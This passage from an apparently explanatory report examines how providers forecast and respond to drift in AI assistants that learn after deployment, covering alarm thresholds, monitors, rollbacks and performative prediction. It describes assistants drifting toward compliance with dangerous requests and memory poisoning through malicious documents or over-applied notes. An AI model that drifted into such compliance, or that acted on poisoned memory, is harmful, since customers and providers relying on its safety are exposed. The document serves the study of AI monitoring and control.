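Lowering the alarm threshold from 9.5% to 8% gives warning three sessions earlier and adds about 210 false alarms per round of tests. Lowering it again to 6.5% gains another three sessions but adds over 1,300 more false alarms. Better measurement also allows earlier warning. Using four times as many prompts halves the standard error, which reduces false alarms at the 6.5% threshold from 1,571 to 225. For 9,900 instances, this requires about 6 million extra prompts per round.

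Requiring two high readings in a row before raising the alarm reduces false alarms but delays the warning by at least one session. At the 8% threshold, false alarms fall from 225 to about 5 if errors are independent. This is well worth the delay for a slow drift, but the delay would use up all the lead time for a change that takes only a session or two.

The same threshold can also give very different lead times for different instances. A rise of two points per session would reach the limit in session 5, and the 8% threshold would give only three or four sessions' notice. A provider should therefore look at the shortest lead times as well as the median, and count events with no warning as having a lead time of zero. Leaving out missed events, as Wang and colleagues do in their table, can make a stricter rule look better than it is.

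### Showing the signs to users

Users see far more of an instance than its provider does, so some warnings could go to them. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) tested a display of a chatbot's internal activity with 246 people. The chatbot ran on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the display covered six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy.

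For each trait, the researchers built a vector $v$ much as Lu and colleagues built the Assistant Axis, but from the contrast between the trait and its opposite. If $a$ is the activation at the last word of the user's message, the score is

$$s = \frac{a\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}.$$

The program can calculate this score before the model starts its reply. On test prompts that asked for a trait at ten different strengths, the scores closely followed the requested strength ($R^2$ of at least 0.90 for every trait).

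Everyone first had a ten-minute session without a display. In the second session, 81 people again had no display, 85 saw a static picture calculated from the chatbot's instructions alone, and 80 saw a picture that changed after every message, along with a chart of each trait's history. Participants rated the six traits before and after the chat, and the researchers compared these ratings with the internal scores.

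People without a display were typically off by 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1, and talking to the chatbot made their error slightly larger. People who saw either display did better, by 0.49 standard deviations before the chat and 0.36 after it. In the ratings after the chat, people who saw the changing display did better than those who saw the static one by 0.32 standard deviations. Only people without a display became more confident that they could predict the chatbot.

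The study is weaker evidence about anticipating drift than it may seem, because participants didn't have to predict how the chatbot would change. In the second session, people with a display looked at it while giving their first ratings, which were of the chatbot's starting profile. Karny and colleagues describe this mainly as a check that people understood the display.

The correct answers also came from the scores shown on the display, so participants could improve by trusting the display even where it predicted behaviour poorly. One participant called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and ignored the display, which showed negative empathy throughout. This was scored as a very large error, although the chatbot's replies read as supportive and an independent judge of the conversation might have agreed with the participant.

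The static display can mislead people by presenting an old measurement as if it were current. One person's chatbot started out mildly empathetic, at +0.08, but its score fell to −0.65 after a question about personal finance, while the display stayed the same. This person noticed the mismatch, but another relied on the display and rated an honest chatbot as mildly sycophantic.

Researchers could test anticipation directly by hiding the display, asking people how the chatbot will behave over the next ten messages, and having independent raters judge the replies. The display would also need an alarm threshold. It currently highlights whichever trait has changed most after each message, however small the change, so the user gets an alert on every turn.

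## Acting on a warning, and scoring forecasts that were acted on

An alarm reduces harm only if someone responds and the response works. The table lists the six main options for the provider of the online shop's assistant, starting with the cheapest and easiest to undo.

| Response | Effect on the assistant | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Measure again | None | Test prompts and time |
| Correct by prompt | Changes the context of the next reply or session | May disrupt work that was going well |
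| Pause learning | Stops further change but keeps what it has learned | Users' corrections no longer last |
| Restrict what is stored | Limits which notes enter memory, or where they apply | Loses some useful notes |
| Roll back | Returns the whole state to an earlier save | Loses everything learned since then |
| Withdraw | Takes it out of service | Users lose the assistant |

The order is only a rule of thumb. A corrective prompt can outlast the session if the assistant writes a note about it, and a provider can reverse a rollback if it saves the current state first. A provider can also restrict storage without deleting notes. Chen and colleagues point out that a legitimate memory can become unsafe when the agent reuses it more widely than it should. For example, a note that the user is an authorised security tester may be true in only one project, so the provider could keep it there and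 block it everywhere else.

### When a response is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the probability of harm if nobody acts, $A$ the harm that the response would avoid if harm were coming, and $C$ the cost of the response. Acting is worthwhile if

$$p\,A > C.$$

Suppose that crossing the line has probability $p$ and would do €50,000 of harm. Pausing learning costs €500 and prevents 60% of crossings, so its expected gain is €30,000$\,p$ − €500. A rollback costs €3,000 and prevents 90%, so its expected gain is €45,000$\,p$ − €3,000. Pausing is worthwhile when $p$ is above 1.7%, and a rollback is better than a pause when $p$ is above 16.7%.

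The informed forecaster from the earlier example gives 40% to the 100 instances with a security audit and 2% to the other 900. The provider therefore rolls back the 100 and pauses the 900, for an expected gain of €1.59 million. With the base-rate forecast of 5.8% for every instance, it would pause all 1,000, for an expected gain of €1.24 million.

The overconfident forecaster gives 80% and 0%. The provider rolls back the right 100 instances but ignores the other 900, which costs it €90,000. Stating 80% instead of 40% does no damage here, because both are above the 16.7% threshold for a rollback. But if a rollback cost €9,500, it would beat a pause only above a risk of 60%. The provider would then act on the stated 80% and roll back 100 instances it should have paused, losing €300,000 in total. Miscalibration leads to a wrong decision when it moves a forecast across a threshold.

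### A high risk doesn't mean that acting will help

The rule above assumes that a response never makes things worse, but some responses do. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measured this for frozen agents. Let $p$ be the share of runs that would fail without intervention, $r$ the share of those that the intervention rescues, and $d$ the share of the other runs that it ruins. The success rate changes by

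$$p\,r - (1-p)\,d,$$

which is positive only if $p > d/(r+d)$.

In one study, a small language model monitored agents and predicted failures. When its stated probability of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to its context. The predictor's AUROC was 0.94, but acting on its predictions often did harm. On one set of questions, the MiniMax-M2.1 agent succeeded 64.0% of the time without interventions and at most 38.5% of the time with them. Recalibrating the predictor hardly changed this. On simulated household tasks, where the Qwen-3-8B agent nearly always failed, the best intervention raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%.

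Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot on 50 tasks before anyone switches such a system on. Their own pilot on the household tasks found $r$ to be about 12% and $d$ about 56%, which put the threshold at 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the formula correctly predicted that intervening would help. However, the published rates suggest that the pilot had only about 16 successful runs and that the intervention ruined 9 of them. With so few successful runs, the true threshold could be anywhere from about 73% to 87%. For a learning system, the comparable harm would be a rollback that erases useful notes from a healthy assistant.

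The same response can also have different effects in cases with the same risk. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) stopped agents partway through household tasks and tried every option from the same point: letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert, or quitting. When the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases. Quitting was best in another 48%, because the expert often couldn't succeed either, and no threshold on the predicted risk could separate the two groups.

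Recalibration doesn't help with this, because it changes the scores without changing their order. On one confidence score, it cut the calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but the average loss compared with the best choice stayed at 0.318. Changing the predictor's training target did help. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on how well a handover turned out instead of on failure, and kept everything else fixed, the average loss fell from 0.51 to 0.09.

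Calibration still matters, because this result assumes that someone can search past outcomes for the best threshold. A provider that instead calculates a threshold like the 1.7% above from costs needs an accurate probability for each response and another for doing nothing.

In a live test on 300 new tasks, controllers could hand a task over to GPT-5.4. A controller trained on the outcomes of each option handed over 35% of tasks and succeeded on 45%, while one that acted on predicted failure handed over 48% and succeeded on 37%. But under the study's scoring, in which a failure subtracts as many points as a success adds, even the better controller scored only 0.03 points higher than quitting every task immediately. The gains were also small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only intervention was to have the same model check its answer.

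A provider could collect the same kind of data by copying flagged instances in controlled trials and giving each copy a different response. Trying the extra option roughly doubled computing use for Zhang and colleagues, though in a separate experiment a quarter of the extra runs gave 92% of the benefit. For coding agents, *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends comparing responses at equal numbers of attempts. A retry can succeed just because the first run was unlucky, so a response that includes an extra attempt has an unfair advantage.

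### When to prompt, and what to put in the prompt

A corrective prompt is the easiest intervention after a warning, and one study has tested when to send it. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four language models play a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Over 28 turns, the models gradually stopped showing the symptoms. Four judge models scored the symptoms from 0 to 54 after every fourth turn. Without intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

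The researchers ran 1,200 conversations and compared two schedules for reminding the model of its persona. The fixed schedule sent a prompt after turns 8, 16 and 24. The adaptive schedule sent one whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from its first value. The prompt either repeated the full persona or briefly reminded the model to follow it. In a further version, a monitoring model identified which symptoms had faded and wrote a specific instruction.

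| Content of the prompt | Timing | Reduction in the rate of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Short reminder | Fixed | 22% |
| Short reminder | Adaptive | 27% |
| Full persona | Fixed | 35% |
| Full persona | Adaptive | 38% |
| Specific instruction | Adaptive | 87% |

The difference between fixed and adaptive timing was well within what chance could produce. Adaptive timing also used more prompts. The typical conversation received four or five of the reminders or repeated personas, compared with three on the fixed schedule. Leins and colleagues conclude that monitoring is more useful for deciding what to correct than when to correct it.

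The timing result applies to a trigger that waits until drift has happened. A forecast could send the prompt earlier, but nobody tested that. The 87% is probably too high as an estimate of real improvement, because the monitor wrote its instructions from the same 18 symptom ratings that the judges used to measure success. The monitor also saw the recent conversation, so the study can't show which part of the monitor's information mattered.

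All this took place within single sessions of frozen models, and the system deleted each prompt after one reply. An assistant with memory might save the correction, which could make it last longer or cause new problems.

### The latest useful moment

A rollback restores the assistant but doesn't undo its past actions. For example, it can't recall an email that gave a stranger a customer's bank details. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) defines a change to the outside world as irreversible if the agent has no operation that would restore the earlier state using only the information it has when it tries to recover. Deleting a file is therefore reversible only if the agent can reach a backup.

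El Hamraoui and colleagues' recovery system starts where the agent seems to have left its task and works backwards, one step at a time. At each step it lists the changes the agent made outside itself and checks the tools' documentation to see which can be undone. If the agent only read things, the system rolls the agent back. If the agent changed anything, the system calls a person, even if the change can be undone. They plan to have later versions undo reversible changes automatically.

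The last chance to prevent irreversible harm may come well before the forecast event. In the earlier example of slow drift, harmful compliance rises steadily from 5% to a limit of 15% over 20 sessions. Suppose that confirming an alarm and rolling back take five sessions. An alarm in session 15 is just early enough to keep the assistant below the limit. But if the assistant receives one dangerous request per session, it will have complied with about 1.35 of these requests on average by then, compared with 0.75 if its rate had stayed at 5%. For an assistant that can deploy code or move money, the provider should measure lead time up to the first irreversible action. The provider could also remove those permissions while checking the alarm, which is less disruptive than a rollback.

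A rollback also needs a suitable saved state. Biswas, Bhatt and Vaidhyanathan (2026), in *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE*, argue that an agent's original prompt and configuration record only its starting point, and propose taking regular snapshots of what it has learned. The provider still has to decide which snapshot to restore. A note that caused the trouble may be weeks older than the first symptom, but restoring an earlier snapshot discards more useful learning. If the agent drifted gradually, there may be no clean snapshot to restore.

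Restoring a clean snapshot may not be enough if the cause is still there. For example, a malicious document left in the assistant's mailbox will mislead it again. El Hamraoui and colleagues therefore give the restored agent a record of the incident. The cause can also spread. If the assistant has copied a bad note into a shared memory or built a new skill from it, restoring one instance leaves the copied note or the skill in place. Chen and colleagues found little research on repairing this kind of spread. They also note that one successful path proves that an attack works, whereas proof of recovery has to cover every place where the bad influence could become active again.

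### When a successful warning looks like a false alarm

Suppose the provider rolls back all 100 audited instances because of their 40% forecasts. The rollback prevents 90% of crossings, so 4 instances cross the line instead of 40. The other 96 now look like false alarms. The correct forecast of 40% gets a Brier score of 0.168, while a forecast of 4% would have scored 0.038.

A forecaster retrained on these outcomes learns to predict 4% for such instances. The table shows the results of retraining after each round, under the costs given earlier. In the first case, the provider can only roll back, which is worthwhile when the risk is above 6.7%. In the second, the provider can also pause learning.

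| Round | Forecast (rollback only) | Share that cross | Forecast (pause or rollback) | Share that cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 4%, rolled back | 40% | 4%, rolled back |
| 2 | 4% | 40%, left alone | 4% | 16%, paused |
| 3 | 40% | 4%, rolled back | 16% | 16%, paused |
| 4 | 4% | 40%, left alone | 16% | 16%, paused |

If the provider can only roll instances back, the forecaster alternates between warning and not warning, and every second group of instances gets no protection. If the provider can also pause instances, the forecasts settle at 16% and are perfectly calibrated. The result is still wrong, though harder to notice, because 16% is just below the threshold for a rollback. The provider keeps pausing instances that it should roll back, and gives up €3,500 of expected gain on each.

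Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, proved that both patterns can occur in medical risk scores. In their influenza example, a high forecast leads to widespread vaccination, the next forecast is low because of the vaccinations, and someone might conclude that vaccination is no longer necessary. In their model, a higher score always leads to more treatment, so each new score $\rho_{e+1}$ is a decreasing function $h$ of the last one, $\rho_e$. If the slope of $h$ is −1 or below where the two scores are equal, the scores end up alternating between two values. If treatment responds gently enough to the score, the scores converge on a value that matches the risk remaining after the treatment it prompts. Liley and colleagues show that this value is generally not the one that prevents the most harm.

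Researchers now call this *performative prediction*. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a cycle in which people fit a model, its use changes the data, and they refit the model. The problem predates machine learning. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought any authoritative economic forecast would invalidate itself by changing what people did. Later scholars replied that a forecast can match the outcome it causes if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast.

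The table's first case has no such forecast because it lacks that continuity. Any forecast above 6.7% leads to a rollback and a 4% crossing rate, and any forecast below it leads to a 40% crossing rate, so no forecast is correct. A response that grew gradually with the forecast would make a calibrated forecast possible, though not necessarily a useful one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasts can shape outcomes and be perfectly calibrated, yet explain none of the variation between cases. For example, if a provider's responses brought every instance to the same final risk, a correct forecast of that risk would not help the provider decide which instances needed the responses.

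### Finding out what would have happened

One remedy is to give separate probabilities of crossing the line if learning continues unchanged, if it is paused, and if the system is rolled back. For the audited shops, these are 40%, 16% and 4%. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, prove that such conditional forecasts always have a correct answer if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. That condition would fail if users saw the 40% and started treating the assistant differently.

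Conditional forecasts take almost no effort to issue, and the decision rule requires them. But they are hard to check, because each instance reveals the result of only one response. If the provider rolls back every instance with a forecast above 16.7%, it never learns whether the 40% forecast was right.

Ordinary proper scores can reward dishonesty when people act on forecasts. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a person chooses whichever of two options has the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 50% and 25%. An honest forecaster leads the person to choose the first option and gets an expected Brier score of 0.25. If it falsely gives that option a 20% chance, the person chooses the second, which is easier to predict, and the expected score improves to 0.19. The false 20% is never tested because the person didn't choose that option. An AI provider could face the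 same problem, since an assistant is easiest to predict when it is out of service. Training a forecaster on such scores could favour exaggerated risks that lead to more withdrawals.

Two corrections remove this incentive. One divides each score by the probability of the response that the instance received, so if the provider leaves 5% of flagged instances alone, each of those counts 20 times. This works only if every response has some chance of being chosen. The other scores groups of instances and removes the part of the error that is due to chance. If $f$ is the forecast for one response, $n$ the number of instances that received it and $\hat p$ the share that crossed the line, the score is

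$$(\hat p - f)^2 - \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}.$$

Its expected value is zero for a correct forecast, whether the event is easy or hard to predict. With a forecast of 40% and 22 crossings among 50 untreated instances, it comes to −0.003, so there is no sign of miscalibration.

Either correction needs some instances that continue untreated, and these can be copies. When an alarm goes off, the provider makes an isolated copy, treats the original and lets the copy continue to learn from simulated users. Biswas and colleagues propose a mirrored copy for a related purpose, to see how an agent that shows signs of drift would handle difficult cases. The copy can't harm a real customer if its tools are simulated as well. Telling a true rate of 30% from a forecast of 40% takes about 180 independent copies, or 3,600 simulated sessions if each copy runs for 20 sessions. If the simulated users are too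 polite, the copies will make the original forecast look too high.

Observing real outcomes without intervention requires leaving some real instances untreated. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) studies this for medical risk scores. A random group of patients receives ordinary care without a score, and researchers train the next score only on that group. Patients who had a low score and received no treatment can't replace this random group. Patients in the holdout group miss the benefit of the score. The argument for the holdout group is that inaccuracies then fall mainly on its members, whereas a score trained on altered outcomes is wrong for everyone. Under the paper's assumptions, the total cost grows with the population $N$ as $N^{2/3}$, so a population eight times as large has four times the cost, or half as much per person.

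For the shops, leaving five of the 100 audited instances untreated would give up an expected €75,000, and five outcomes are too few to learn much from. A holdout therefore suits warnings about minor problems, such as a careless writing style. A random delay is gentler, because every instance eventually gets help. If the provider responds at once to a random half of these warnings and after five sessions to the rest, the comparison shows what happens in those five sessions, but it can't test a 20-session forecast.

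A provider could combine these remedies by issuing conditional forecasts for every alarm, using copies of the system to check the serious alarms, and randomising delays in responding to the minor ones. It could then compare copies with delayed instances on the minor alarms to learn how far to trust the copies on the serious ones.

### Designing systems that stay predictable

Developers can also reduce the need for warnings by changing how a system learns. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest contractive update rules, which shrink any difference between two copies of a system at each update. Suppose that each update multiplies the gap by 0.9 and that new experience then adds at most 0.01:

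$$g_{n+1} \le 0.9\,g_n + 0.01.$$

Two copies that start out identical never differ by more than $0.01/(1-0.9) = 0.1$, however long they run.

The drawback is that the rule shrinks useful differences as well as harmful ones. The effect of anything a user teaches the assistant also fades by a tenth at each update, so only 12% is left after 20 updates. A developer might apply the rule to traits such as honesty and refusals while letting the assistant keep facts about the project. That would work only if the two can be separated, and the cases where narrow training had broad effects suggest that separating them will be difficult when learning changes the weights.

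A second option is gated learning, which stops a system from accumulating more experience than forecasts can reliably cover before someone checks it. If forecasts are reliable for 20 sessions, the assistant could queue new notes, run a test every 20 sessions, and start using the notes only after the test. Corrections would then take effect after about ten sessions on average, and users would have to repeat themselves in the meantime. Cursor already works roughly this way with one central model, but gating millions of separate memories would bring back the burden of constant retesting unless the tests were very short.

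Automatic pauses, or circuit breakers, slow learning only when there seems to be a reason. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose pausing or reversing learning when a monitor finds that the system is becoming unpredictable or approaching unknown territory. How much learning time is lost needlessly depends on the false alarm rate. If a healthy instance has a 5% chance of a false alarm each week, and each one leads to a week's pause, it loses about 5% of its learning time. The loss would be uneven, because unusual but harmless customers would probably trigger most of the pauses. A pause also stops the assistant from learning corrections that would have made it safer. Because a pause changes the outcome, the provider has to score the forecast that triggered it by one of the methods above.

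Pacchiardi and colleagues expect systems whose goal is to seek novelty to be more sensitive to small differences, but also to reach states that testers would otherwise never see. Systems that aim to avoid surprise should be steadier but may settle into habits that are hard to change. Nobody has yet compared these designs on deployed assistants, so the size of each trade-off is unknown. Developers also choose whether to use these designs, and one whose assistant learns more slowly than a competitor's has a commercial reason to drop them.

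### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has rules for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to deal with any such feedback loops. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Changes from continued learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation at the first assessment. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life.

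These duties cover uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, so they normally wouldn't apply to a shop's coding assistant. The Act originally applied most of them from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so providers need to check which dates are in force.

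A US law of December 2022 lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each. The FDA's non-binding guidance, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The description should state whether software will make the changes automatically and whether they will differ between sites or patients.

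Liley and colleagues criticised an earlier FDA proposal to allow updates under performance monitoring, because the monitoring data would include the effects of treatment that the score had prompted. A change plan has the same weakness unless its protocol specifies how to obtain untreated outcomes.

Neither the EU rules nor the FDA rules require a calibrated forecast of how a particular instance will behave. The closest equivalents are the EU's description of predetermined changes in performance and the FDA's assessment of benefits and risks. The provider prepares both for the product as a whole, before the system has learned anything from its users.
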